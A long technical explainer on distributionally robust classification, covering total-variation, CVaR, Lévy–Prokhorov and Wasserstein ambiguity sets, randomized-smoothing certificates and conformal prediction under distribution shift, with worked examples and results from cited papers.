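At c = ½, the average equals ½ − R*. If δ is smaller than this, the cap stays above ½, so the classifier still gives the more likely label higher confidence at every input. The same holds for the restricted ball if both labels can occur at every input. If δ is larger, the best response is a confidence of ½ everywhere. Theorem 2 does not cover TV distance, but its conclusion still holds in this setting when δ is below ½ − R*.

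In the earlier example with 80% positives, a flexible model trained this way at δ = 0.05 would keep the Bayes threshold instead of moving to the best threshold against a pointwise attacker.

### Limited models and steeper losses

A real model cannot represent every function, and it learns from finitely many records. Theorem 3 of Hu and colleagues applies to any such model with a single real-valued score, including a neural network. It shows that every stationary point of training against an f-divergence ball is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A stationary point is a parameter setting at which the training objective has zero slope.

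A steeper loss multiplies the slope of the original loss by a factor that never decreases as the original loss grows. The exponential loss, for example, multiplies the slope of the logistic loss by e raised to the logistic loss. A record on the wrong side of the boundary with a score of 3 has a logistic loss of 3.05, so it contributes a gradient 21 times as large under the exponential loss.

Theorem 3 does not require f to be differentiable, and for the restricted TV ball the sorting procedure gives the factor. It is 0 for the easiest records, 1 for those in the middle, and 1 + δn for the hardest of n records. If several records tie as hardest, they share the extra weight. Hu and colleagues also show that a steeper version of a convex, calibrated loss remains calibrated if the factor is positive at the decision boundary. For the TV ball, the factor is positive there whenever the model classifies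 more than a fraction δ of the training records correctly.

Training against the ball still aims to fit the training distribution, but with a loss that is more sensitive to hard records. With a limited model, the new loss can move the decision boundary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this reduces errors under a shift. Hu and colleagues contrast this with regression, which often uses the same loss for training and evaluation, so that a lower worst-case training loss is itself a gain.

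### Reweighting records and reweighting groups

The "adult" results given earlier come from experiments on eight datasets, each randomly split into training and test data 50 times. Hu and colleagues trained the same linear models in the ordinary way, against changes in group proportions, and against an attacker who can reweight every record separately. Each cell below gives the test error, followed by the worst-case test error when group proportions can change.

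| Dataset and groups | Ordinary training | Record reweighting | Group reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| letter, classes | 14.3%, 36.6% | 15.2%, 34.7% | 19.3%, 22.5% |
| 20newsgroups, classes | 28.9%, 44.1% | 30.6%, 45.0% | 34.7%, 40.0% |
| satimage, sub-categories | 36.4%, 62.1% | 44.2%, 66.2% | 40.7%, 50.5% |
| MNIST, sub-categories | 13.3%, 22.6% | 13.7%, 23.2% | 17.3%, 19.9% |

Record reweighting had a higher average test error than ordinary training in all twelve comparisons that Hu and colleagues report, though the difference on the "adult" dataset was only 0.1 percentage points. The worst-case error over an f-divergence ball rises with the ordinary error, so these models also did worse against the attacker they were trained to resist. However, record reweighting did achieve the lowest worst-case surrogate loss.

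Group reweighting works differently because all records in a group share one weight. Suppose two equally large groups have average losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With a Kullback–Leibler ball, the attacker gives each group a weight proportional to exp(L/c), where L is the group's average loss and the radius determines c. If c = 1, the weights are 0.62 and 1.38. Easy records in the harder group gain as much weight as difficult ones, so training has to improve the group as a whole.

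Hu and colleagues suggest grouping records by class, by sub-category, or by the time and place of collection, reasoning that data collected in the same circumstances are likely to become more or less common together. In their experiments, the models were trained for the same kind of shift they were tested on, so the results do not show how well a model performs when a shift does not follow its groups.

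### Randomized ensembles

An attacker who must respect a CVaR limit can multiply the weight of any record by at most 1/α. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that the CVaR of the 0-1 loss over the worst fraction α is

min(1, R/α)

for any deterministic classifier with error rate R on the data. The attacker simply concentrates on the errors. A classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest CVaR error, and training on CVaR cannot improve on it by this measure.

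A randomized classifier can do better. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, five models are each 90% accurate, and at least four of them are right on every record. If the classifier picks one of the five at random for each prediction, its average error is still 10%, but the errors are spread over half the records, each of which has a 20% chance of being misclassified. The CVaR for α = 0.1 is therefore 0.2, compared with 1 for any one of the models alone.

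The comparison holds average accuracy fixed. The example shows that randomization can beat any single one of the five models, but not that it beats every deterministic combination of them. A deterministic majority vote of the five would make no errors on the same data.

Choosing randomly among the five models reduces worst-case error against a TV attacker in the restricted ball, but not in the unrestricted one. In the restricted ball with δ = 0.05, the attacker can move mass only to records with a 20% chance of error, so the random choice has a worst-case error of 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.11, compared with 0.15 for a single model. In the unrestricted ball, the attacker can take an input on which all five models agree and give it the wrong label, so the worst-case error is 0.15 for both.

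Zhai and colleagues build such ensembles by boosting, which trains models in sequence, each giving more weight to records that earlier models misclassified. They then use a linear program with validation data to choose the probability of picking each model that minimizes the CVaR error. They tested the method on a dataset about criminal reoffending (COMPAS), a face dataset (CelebA) and two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), with 50 or 100 models per ensemble and five repetitions.

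For small α, the ensembles had a much lower CVaR test error than a single model with ordinary training. For large α the two were close, because the linear program put almost all the probability on the first model. In theory, getting within 0.1 of the guaranteed error on a dataset of 50,000 records takes at least 500 models, but in practice the gains slowed after about 30. Training 30 models took three to six times as long as ordinary training.

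Zhai and colleagues observe that the ensembles do better on the worst cases by making more errors on the majority. They also warn that people could exploit the randomness, for instance by resubmitting a credit card application until the classifier approves it.

### Accuracy on the worst-served group

Chen and colleagues recently studied subpopulation shift, in which some groups become more common than they were in training. They used CivilComments, a dataset for recognizing toxic online comments, and divided the test comments into 16 groups by label and by the identity mentioned. They trained a linear classifier on the same fixed features with every method and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. The last column adds 0.05 to the mean error to give the worst-case error over a TV ball with δ = 0.05.

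| Training method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | TV-robust error, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.891 | 0.022 | 0.159 |
| CVaR | 0.835 | 0.230 | 0.215 |
| Chi-squared ball | 0.798 | 0.247 | 0.252 |
| Group reweighting | 0.770 | 0.456 | 0.280 |
| Group reweighting with contamination | 0.828 | 0.516 | 0.222 |

Ordinary training has the best mean accuracy and therefore the lowest TV-robust error, but its worst-group accuracy is only 2%. The two methods that reweight individual records raise this to about 24%, and methods that use group labels reach about twice that. So reweighting helps some subpopulations here, even though it makes the classifier worse against a TV attacker, who is not confined to those groups.

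This does not contradict the theorems of Hu and colleagues. A linear classifier on fixed features cannot fit every group equally well, so a steeper loss can change which groups it fits best.

The method in the last row, from Chen and colleagues, reweights the groups and lets the attacker add a fraction of new data inside the bounded region. Group reweighting on the same filtered training data, without the attacker's added data, reached a worst-group accuracy of only 0.453, so the improvement does not come from the region.

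Chen and colleagues also tested regression by training on house prices in eastern California and predicting prices in the west. The average error was about $127,000 for ordinary training, $130,000 for CVaR and $107,000 for their contamination method. But their method started from a fitted model of the data instead of the raw records, so contamination may not account for the whole gain.

### Accuracy under a pointwise attack

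Hu, Zhai, Chen and their colleagues all used unaltered test inputs, so their experiments do not measure accuracy under a pointwise attack. In theory, training against a TV ball can increase or reduce that accuracy.

The earlier example shows how. Feature 1 is large (±1) and right 90% of the time, while feature 2 is small (±0.1) and right 99% of the time. Suppose the two features err independently, and we train a logistic regression (a linear classifier with cross-entropy) twice, once in the ordinary way and once against the restricted TV ball with δ = 0.05.

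| | Ordinary training | TV training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on feature 1 | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| Weight on feature 2 | 45.95 | 26.00 |
| Mean cross-entropy | 0.039 | 0.086 |
| Worst-case cross-entropy, δ = 0.05 | 0.378 | 0.226 |
| Error | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| TV-robust error, δ = 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Pointwise risk, ε = 0.12 | 0.109 | 1 |

Both classifiers' predictions match the sign of feature 2 on the original data, so they have the same error and the same TV-robust error. TV training reduces the worst-case loss by 40%, but it also makes the classifier rely almost entirely on feature 2, whose sign a small change can reverse.

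The TV attacker's worst distribution contains many records on which both features point to the wrong label. In that distribution, feature 2 is right about 94% of the time when feature 1 agrees with it and 92% of the time when feature 1 disagrees, so feature 1 adds very little information and training gives it little weight. Ordinary training gives feature 1 enough weight to protect most records when an attacker with ε = 0.12 reverses feature 2, but TV training does not.

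If the features swap scales, so that feature 1 takes the values −0.1 and 0.1 and feature 2 takes the values −1 and 1, the weights adjust and every loss and error rate on unaltered data stays the same. But a small change can now reverse feature 1 instead of feature 2, and TV training reduces the classifier's reliance on feature 1. With ε = 0.3, the pointwise risk is 1 after ordinary training and 0.01 after TV training.

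The TV objective is the same in both versions because it depends on the losses and their probabilities but not on the distances between inputs. By contrast, Gotoh and colleagues show that, for a small radius, a Wasserstein ball based on average distance penalizes the steepest rise in loss per unit of distance from a data point. They also warn that a solution robust over one ambiguity set can be more fragile over another than a solution from ordinary training, which happens here when feature 2 has the smaller scale.

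## Can a total-variation bound certify a classifier against pointwise attacks?

A total-variation (TV) bound can certify a classifier against pointwise attacks if the classifier adds random noise to its inputs. A small change to an input then produces a noise distribution that largely overlaps the original, and the TV distance between the two limits how much the classifier's output can change. The bound applies to the noise around a single input, not to the data distribution.

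### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. Given an input x, g makes many copies of it, adds normal noise η with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, and returns the class that f chooses most often. Ideally,

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + η) = c is largest

Let p be the probability of that top class. Noisy copies of neighbouring inputs come from nearly the same distribution, so p changes only gradually from one input to the next, even if the base classifier's answer changes abruptly.

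Suppose an attacker moves x by a vector of length r. The noise distribution keeps its shape and moves by the same vector. Since the noise has the same spread in every direction, only the coordinate along the move matters, and the problem reduces to the two shifted bell curves of an earlier section:

TV distance = 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, write the same quantity as erf(r/(2√2σ)), which does not depend on the number of coordinates. A shift of half a standard deviation gives a TV distance of 0.197, whether the input is a single sensor reading or a photograph.

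### The TV certificate

"f returns the top class" is an event, so the move can lower its probability by at most the TV distance. With two classes, the vote stays the same as long as the probability remains above ½:

p − [2Φ(r/2σ) − 1] > ½

Solving for r gives a certificate, a radius within which no attack can change the prediction:

r < 2σΦ⁻¹((p + ½)/2)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If f returns the top class on 90% of noisy copies, the radius is 1.05σ. The argument holds for any f, including a neural network of any size.

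*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves a version for any number of classes and any noise distribution. The prediction is safe if the gap between the two highest class probabilities is more than twice the TV distance, because the top class's probability can fall by at most the TV distance and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount.

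### Why the tight certificate reaches further

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that p alone can justify. With two classes it is

r < σΦ⁻¹(p)

| Top-class probability p | TV certificate | Tight certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.8 | 0.77σ | 0.84σ |
| 0.9 | 1.05σ | 1.28σ |
| 0.99 | 1.32σ | 2.33σ |
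| 0.999 | 1.35σ | 3.09σ |

To derive the tight radius, Cohen and colleagues ask which base classifier with top-class probability p would lose the most when the noise moves. Such a classifier should return the top class where noisy copies become rarest after the move. The likelihood ratio, the density after the move divided by the density before it, measures this, and for normal noise it rises steadily in the direction of the move. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, its top-class probability is

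Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

which stays above ½ exactly when r < σΦ⁻¹(p). A larger radius is impossible without more information, because f might be this classifier.

TV distance reduces the likelihood ratio to one number, the largest possible drop in any event's probability. When the input moves by r = 1.5σ, that drop is 0.547, and it occurs for an event whose probability was 0.773 before the move. An event with p = 0.99 must also include noisy copies that become more likely after the move, so its probability drops less. It can fall only to 0.796, but the TV lower bound is 0.443, which gives no certificate. The TV bound is exact when p = Φ(r/2σ) and too pessimistic for any other p.

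The radius certified by the TV bound is also at most 1.35σ, even at p = 1, because a larger shift gives a TV distance above ½, and the bound then allows the top class to lose its majority. The tight radius, in contrast, grows without limit as p approaches 1.

The threshold classifier from the ten-record example shows both effects. Smoothing does not change its predictions because its boundary is already flat, and Cohen and colleagues show that for linear classifiers the tight radius is the true distance to the boundary. With σ = 0.5, the record at 0.3 has a tight radius of 0.3 and a TV radius of 0.287. The record at 5 has a tight radius of 5 and a TV radius of 0.67.

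With uniform noise, the TV certificate is tight. The likelihood ratio is 1 wherever the old and new noise overlap, so an event's probability can fall by the full TV distance if the event includes the entire region that only the old noise covers. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is uniform between −b and b. By Blum and colleagues' formula, if the coordinates change by amounts adding up to s, the TV distance between the old and new noise is at most s/(2b). With two classes, the prediction is therefore safe whenever s < 2b(p − ½).

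### Certificates for real images

A neural network's p has no usable formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and 100,000 more to compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the network assigns all n copies to that class, the bound is 0.001^(1/n). Increasing n from 100 to 100,000 then raises the tight radius from 1.50σ to 3.81σ, but the TV radius only from 1.15σ to 1.35σ.

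Cohen and colleagues trained networks on noisy images and tested them on 500 images from ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value. The last column gives the TV certificate's upper limit at the same noise level.

| Radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Largest possible TV radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
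| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.67 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 0.67 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 1.35 |

The TV certificate would give a certified accuracy of zero in every row. Using it at a radius of 0.5 would take a noise level of at least 0.37, which costs accuracy. (A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by its full range of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.)

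The choice of certificate hardly matters at small radii. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 56% on ImageNet for a radius of 0.14 with σ = 0.5. At that setting, the TV certificate requires a top-class probability of 0.611, and the tight certificate 0.610.

Certified accuracy also bounds the pointwise adversarial risk. If g is correct and certified at radius ε on 49% of the data, then R_ε(g) is at most 51%, apart from sampling error. The bound may be loose because some uncertified predictions may also be safe.

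### Attacks that change every pixel

All these radii measure the Euclidean length of the move. Image research most often uses an ℓ∞ limit instead, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. For an image with d pixel values, such an attack can have a Euclidean length of ε√d, so the noise has to grow with √d to certify the same ε.

Blum and colleagues prove that no other noise distribution avoids this growth. They require the noise to protect every base classifier whenever the gap between the two highest class probabilities exceeds some γ. Every allowed move must then change the noise distribution by a TV distance of at most γ. Otherwise, some event would lose more than γ in probability, and they use that event to build a base classifier whose prediction flips.

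Noise on a line must be spread out if shifting it by a distance s changes its distribution by at most γ in total variation. If the line is divided into intervals of length s, the shift moves the probability in each interval to the next, so the increases in probability from one interval to the next add up to at most γ. Intervals far from the centre contain almost no probability, so no interval can contain more than γ. If γ = 0.1, at most 40% of the noise lies within 2s of zero, because that range consists of four intervals.

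In d dimensions, Blum and colleagues find at least d/2 perpendicular directions in which an ℓ∞ attacker can move an input by a distance of order ε√d. The noise has to spread out in all of them. Adding up these requirements by Pythagoras' theorem gives

average squared noise per pixel value ≥ ε² · d · (1 − γ)/(800γ²)

A further step shows that the growth with d affects 99% of the pixel values, so a noise distribution cannot confine it to a few of them. The factor d disappears for a Euclidean budget.

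If γ = 0.5 and the attacker can change each pixel value by 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the formula requires a typical noise size of at least 22 for a 32 × 32 colour image and at least 155 for a 224 × 224 one. Normal noise with the tight certificate needs far more, 657 and about 4,600, because the constant in the theorem is loose, and Blum and colleagues did not try to optimize it. But both requirements grow at the same rate with image size, so no other noise distribution can improve on normal noise by more than a constant factor.

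They also tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, with an attacker who can change each pixel value by 2. Using a network trained to resist attacks under noise, the tight certificate gave a certified accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 60.8% for the best earlier method in their comparison. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 78.8%. At their noise level, the tight certificate requires a top-class probability of about 0.99985 to certify an image, and the TV certificate could not certify any image.

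### Does the limit come from the noise or from the certificate?

The required noise grows with resolution, but Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images also remain recognizable under stronger noise, so smoothing can use a larger σ. The two effects can cancel. If an image grows from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels without gaining detail, each original pixel becomes 16 copies. An attack on every pixel then has four times the ℓ2 norm, and certifying against it takes four times the noise, but averaging the 16 copies divides the noise by four. Blum and colleagues resized CIFAR-10 images to three sizes, raised σ in proportion to √d, and found similar certified accuracy at each size. Certification is hard when the attacker can change many pixels that each carry separate information, so their theorem does not imply that higher resolution alone makes it harder.

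Other impossibility results apply to smoothing more broadly. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) treats a smoothing scheme as a map from inputs to noise distributions. A useful scheme must send nearby inputs to distributions with a small TV distance and distant inputs to distributions that a classifier can tell apart. Whether such a map exists depends on whether TV distances can represent the distances between inputs without much distortion. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) bounds the largest radius that specific noise distributions, including uniform ones, can certify for all classifiers.

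Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) reply in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* that these limits arise because the certificates use so little information about f. The usual certificate measures f under a single noise distribution and takes the worst case over all classifiers consistent with that measurement. The perfect certificate would instead use f's own lowest top-class probability within the radius.

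Their main example uses uniform noise in a Euclidean ball, where the single-noise certificate reduces to p minus the TV distance. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a ball and a slightly shifted copy have almost no overlap. A base classifier that returns the same class almost everywhere has p = 1 and is perfectly safe, but the certified lower bound on its top-class probability falls to zero as the dimension grows.

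Ettedgui and colleagues also looked for this effect in three networks trained on CIFAR-10. If the single-noise certificate is the best possible at an input, the top-class probability must fall when the noise ball grows slightly. The probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so a better certificate exists for those.

Querying f with more noise distributions narrows the gap. The extra queries are used only to analyse f, so they leave the smoothed classifier and its accuracy unchanged. With enough distributions, Ettedgui and colleagues can approximate the perfect certificate as closely as they like, but the number needed generally grows exponentially with the dimension. Prior knowledge of the decision boundary can reduce that number. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adds the slope of the top-class probability at x, which gives a radius at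 least as large as the standard one, with equality only for linear classifiers. Ettedgui and colleagues warn that computing such slopes takes an extremely large amount of computation.

These replies do not refute Blum and colleagues' theorem, which covers noise that must protect every base classifier. A particular network may be safe with less noise, but proving it requires information that today's certificates do not use.

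### Distributional adversarial loss

A per-input TV bound can also guide training. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, give each example x a set U(x) of distributions. The attacker picks one of them, and chance then picks the input that the classifier h receives:

distributional adversarial loss = average over (x, y) of the largest probability, over u in U(x), that h(z) ≠ y when z follows u

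The worst-case risk over U(x) is the pointwise adversarial risk when U(x) consists of all point masses within ε of x. If U(x) contains only a noise distribution around x, the risk is the ordinary error rate on noisy data.

Suppose each U(x) contains at most k distributions. The learner draws n clean examples and m samples from each of their distributions, and picks the classifier with the lowest loss on this training set. For every classifier in the model class, the training loss is then within a tolerance a of the true loss, with probability at least 1 − q, if m is at least of order (1/a²) log(1/a) and n is of order

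(1/a²) · [V · log(mk/a) + log(1/q)]

Here V is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the model class can produce. The number of distributions appears only inside a logarithm. Limiting the attacker's choices matters because, according to an earlier proof cited by Ahmadi and colleagues, a finite VC dimension does not guarantee that a learner restricted to the model class can succeed against arbitrary pointwise perturbation sets.

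A smoothing attacker can choose the noise distribution around any of the infinitely many points within r of x. The noise distribution around x itself can represent them all, because each lies within TV distance 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1 of it. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that training on such representatives adds at most this distance to the error bound. A learner can therefore train on noisy copies of clean examples without simulating any attack. If the classifier errs on 5% of noisy copies and r = σ/2, its loss under attack is at most 0.05 + 0.197 = 0.247, plus the estimation error.

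This figure applies to a classifier that labels a single noisy copy. A vote over many copies fails only if at least half of the labels are wrong, so the share of examples on which an attack can defeat the vote is at most twice the loss, or 0.494. Ahmadi and colleagues use a similar argument to replace fresh noise with a fixed list drawn in advance, which makes the classifier deterministic. The list's length grows with the logarithm of the number of moves open to the attacker, which their theorem assumes is finite.

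### A ball around each input or around the data

Kumar and colleagues use TV distance for noise distributions but reject it as a measure of shift between data distributions, because it is at its maximum whenever the two share no inputs. Adding noise to the inputs removes this problem. When all ten records of the running example shift by 0.01, adding normal noise with σ = 0.5 to the inputs before and after the shift lowers the TV distance from 1 to at most 0.008.

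They use this to bound the accuracy of a classifier that labels one noisy copy of each input. If an attacker moves the inputs by an average distance of ε, without changing labels, then

accuracy after the attack ≥ accuracy before the attack − [2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1]

Each input loses at most the TV distance for its own move. This distance is concave in the length of the move, so the average loss is at most the TV distance at the average length. An attacker therefore cannot exceed this bound by moving a few inputs far and leaving most unchanged.

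If a classifier labels a single copy of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, a pointwise attack with budget ε can raise its error rate by at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, whatever the base classifier. A single TV radius is therefore valid for all such classifiers, whereas without noise no useful radius around the data distribution covered every classifier. The bound does not carry over to classifiers that take a vote over many noisy copies, because a tiny change in p, the probability of the top class under noise, can flip the vote. If p is 0.51 for every input, no certificate based on p alone can exceed a radius of 0.025σ.

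The bound on average accuracy takes little compute. Kumar and colleagues certify a whole CIFAR-10 distribution in about 25 seconds, using one noisy copy per input, while Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each image. But the average does not identify which predictions are safe. Even if accuracy is guaranteed to be 80%, an attack could always succeed on one particular patient's scan. A ball around the data distribution has the same weakness, as in the earlier examples with a rare class. To protect the prediction for that scan, a developer has to bound the change in the noise around it and check that the scan's own p is high enough.

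Zargarbashi and colleagues give up part of this protection to reduce computation. Ordinary smoothing takes about 2,000 runs of the network per image. Their method replaces the certification step with a single run, calibrated on a sample of clean images, but still needs 50 runs to choose the label by a vote. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, it approves 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. It guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will have a prediction that was changed by an attack and still approved, so an attack may have changed the prediction for any particular approved image.

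## Can one ambiguity set allow both small moves and displaced mass?

A Lévy–Prokhorov (LP) ball allows both small moves and displaced mass, because its attacker can move all the mass by at most ε and also move a fraction ρ of it any distance. For example, a hospital might have a new instrument that shifts every reading slightly and clerks who mistype 2% of the records. A small W∞ ball covers only the instrument's shift and a small TV ball covers only the typing errors, but an LP ball covers both.

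### The worst case over an LP ball

A distribution Q lies in the LP ball around P if some coupling of P and Q moves at most ρ of the mass farther than ε. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that the attacker can reach every such Q in two steps, first moving P within a W∞ ball of radius ε and then moving the result within a TV ball of radius ρ.

The proof splits the coupling into short moves, of at most ε, and long moves. The attacker first makes only the short moves and leaves the rest of the mass in place, which gives a distribution within W∞ distance ε of P. The attacker then makes the long moves, which involve at most ρ of the mass and so change the distribution by at most ρ in TV distance. Conversely, after any two steps of this kind, at least 1 − ρ of the mass is still within ε of where it started.

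The worst-case error follows from results derived earlier. As before, small moves keep the label fixed, while displaced mass may take any label. After the first step, the error set E has probability at most R_ε(h), the pointwise adversarial risk. The second step adds at most ρ. An attacker who first causes every error that small moves can cause, and then overwrites a fraction ρ of the records that h still classifies correctly, reaches both limits. If E is non-empty,

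LP-robust risk of h = min(1, R_ε(h) + ρ)

Setting ε = 0 gives the formula for the TV ball, and setting ρ = 0 gives the pointwise attack. With the threshold at 0, an attacker with ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05 can raise the error on the ten records to 0.35.

The LP ball corrects the ranking in the two-feature example, where the classifier that a small change defeats ranked higher under a TV ball. With ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.05, the worst-case error is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 for the classifier that uses the large feature and 1 for the one that uses the small feature.

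However, only ε can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Like δ in the TV ball, ρ never does, so the best classifier against a pointwise attacker is also the best one against an LP attacker with the same ε. For the ten records, that is still the threshold at 1.5, with a risk of 0.25.

### Prediction sets that survive a shift

The budget ρ has more influence when a model can give several answers when it is uncertain. Conformal prediction makes a classifier return a set of labels designed to contain the true label with a stated probability, such as 90%. The user gives each pair (x, y) a score that is high when the label looks wrong for the input, such as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to y. The threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of the scores on a separate calibration sample. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

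The 90% guarantee can fail if new data differ from the calibration data. Aolaritei and colleagues restore it for any new distribution in an LP ball. They first reduce the problem to one dimension by working with scores instead of data. If the score changes by at most k per unit of distance between pairs, then every data distribution in an LP ball with budgets ε and ρ gives a score distribution in an LP ball with budgets kε and ρ.

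On a line, the worst case is easy to find. Let F(q) be the share of calibration scores at or below a threshold q. The attacker raises every score by kε and then moves a fraction ρ of the remaining low scores above q. The share of new cases whose set contains the true label can therefore fall to

F(q − kε) − ρ

This is the LP risk formula with "the score exceeds q" as the error. To keep 90% coverage when ρ = 0.05, the user takes the 95th percentile instead of the 90th and adds kε to it. With 1,000 calibration records, the finite-sample correction raises the percentile to 95.2. If ρ reaches 0.10, the attacker can push a tenth of the scores arbitrarily high, so no finite threshold is safe.

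With the logarithmic score, adding kε to the threshold multiplies the minimum probability a label needs to be included in the prediction set by e^(−kε). At kε = 0.5, a cut-off of 10% falls to 6.1%, so the set can include more labels.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their LP method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on ImageNet. They added random noise between −u and u to every pixel and changed a fraction p of the test labels, using three settings, from p = 0.01 and u = 0.25 up to p = 0.05 and u = 1. The target coverage was 90%, and they repeated each test on 30 random splits. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the noise grew. The LP method stayed valid, as did an earlier method based on a chi-squared ball. The two methods' prediction sets were similar in size on ImageNet, but the LP sets were much smaller on MNIST.

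The comparison favours the LP method in one respect, because the simulated shifts combine a small change to every image with a large change to a few labels. This also made ρ easy to set, since it could equal p. For the other budget, the constant k estimated from data was too large to be practical, so Aolaritei and colleagues used k = 2 throughout. That value worked in these tests but lacks the theorem's guarantee.

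A third test used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with new data from cameras in other places. Nobody designed this shift to fit an LP ball. Several combinations of the two budgets gave 90% coverage, and the best gave sets of about 7 of the 182 possible classes. Aolaritei and colleagues found these combinations by checking coverage on the test data, which a user could not do before deployment.

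### Budgeting mass times distance

A Wasserstein ball of finite order combines the two budgets into one. In the order-1 ball of radius r, the mass moves a distance of at most r on average. Moving 10% of the mass by 0.2 uses as much of the budget as moving 1% by 2.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, work out how an attacker should use this budget when labels are fixed. Each record has a distance to error, which is how far its input must move before h misclassifies it. A record that is already misclassified has distance 0. Every unit of mass that crosses the boundary adds one unit of error, however far it moved, so the attacker moves records across the boundary in order of increasing distance until the budget runs out, splitting the last record if necessary.

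For the ten records with a threshold at 0, the nearest correctly classified record is 0.3 from an error. Moving all of its mass costs 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. A budget of r = 0.02 pays for two thirds of it, which raises the error from 0.1 to 0.167. In general, as long as the budget does not cover the whole of any correctly classified record,

worst-case error = R(h) + r/η(h)

where η(h) is the smallest distance to error among the records that h classifies correctly.

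This formula favors a wide margin. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, if r is small enough, the best classifier is the one that keeps the correctly classified records as far from error as possible, among all classifiers that make the fewest errors. For the ten records, every threshold makes at least one error, and the widest margin among thresholds that make only one is 0.5, at a threshold of 1.5. For r = 0.02, this threshold has a worst-case error of 0.14.

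If a pointwise budget lets the attacker move each input by at most 0.1, every threshold between 1.2 and 1.8 has the same risk of 0.1. Widening the margin beyond ε does not improve the pointwise objective, but it always improves the order-1 objective.

Larger budgets have a similar interpretation. To raise the error rate to a fraction s, the attacker must bring the closest fraction s of the data to an error, at a total cost of s times its average distance. So the worst-case error is at most s exactly when

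s × (average distance to error over the closest fraction s of the data) ≥ r

The average in this condition is the CVaR of the distance, with small distances treated as the bad cases. With the threshold at 0, the closest 30% of the ten records have distances of 0, 0.3 and 0.4, so the attacker must move the data by an average of 0.07 over all ten records to reach an error rate of 0.3. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that minimizing the worst-case error is equivalent to maximizing this CVaR, with s set to the lowest worst-case error achievable in the model class. Training against the order-1 ball therefore increases the distance between the boundary and the most exposed data, but does not take into account how far away the rest is.

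### What happens when labels have a price

Chen and Xie, in *Distributionally Robust Universal Classification*, also let the attacker change labels, and they count each label change as a move of distance κ. The attacker uses the shorter move for each record, so the record's distance to error becomes the smaller of κ and its original distance. The rest of the calculation stays the same. For the ten records with a threshold at 0 and r = 0.5, the error can approach 0.51 with fixed labels, as found earlier, and can reach 0.73 if labels can change with κ = 1. Because no record is more than κ from error, the attacker can raise any classifier's error to 1 once r reaches κ.

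A TV ball appears here as a special case. Suppose every correctly classified record is at least κ from an error. All of them then cost κ, and the worst-case error is

min(1, R(h) + r/κ)

which is the TV-robust risk with δ = r/κ. With cheap relabelling, the order-1 ball thus loses its ability to distinguish between classifiers with different margins. It keeps that ability only if changing a label costs more than moving the nearest inputs.

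### The two features again

In the two-feature example, suppose labels are fixed and distance is the largest change to any feature (ℓ∞). Each classifier's correctly classified records are then all the same distance from error. That distance is 1 for the classifier that uses feature 1 and 0.1 for the one that uses feature 2. An order-1 budget of 0.02 therefore adds 0.02/1 = 0.02 to the first classifier's error and 0.02/0.1 = 0.20 to the second's.

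| Classifier | Ordinary risk | TV, δ = 0.05 | LP, ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.05 | Order-1 Wasserstein, r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of feature 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Sign of feature 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The last two balls both give the same ranking of the classifiers as the pointwise attack with ε = 0.2, but not at every radius. The classifier that uses feature 2 ranks first under the order-1 ball when r is below 0.01, and under the LP ball when ε is below 0.1. A developer therefore still has to know roughly how large the small changes will be.

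The table also shows how much the two balls differ for a fragile classifier. The LP attacker can reverse feature 2 in every record because such short moves don't count toward its limit. Every move counts toward the order-1 attacker's limit, so it can reverse the feature in only a fifth of the records.

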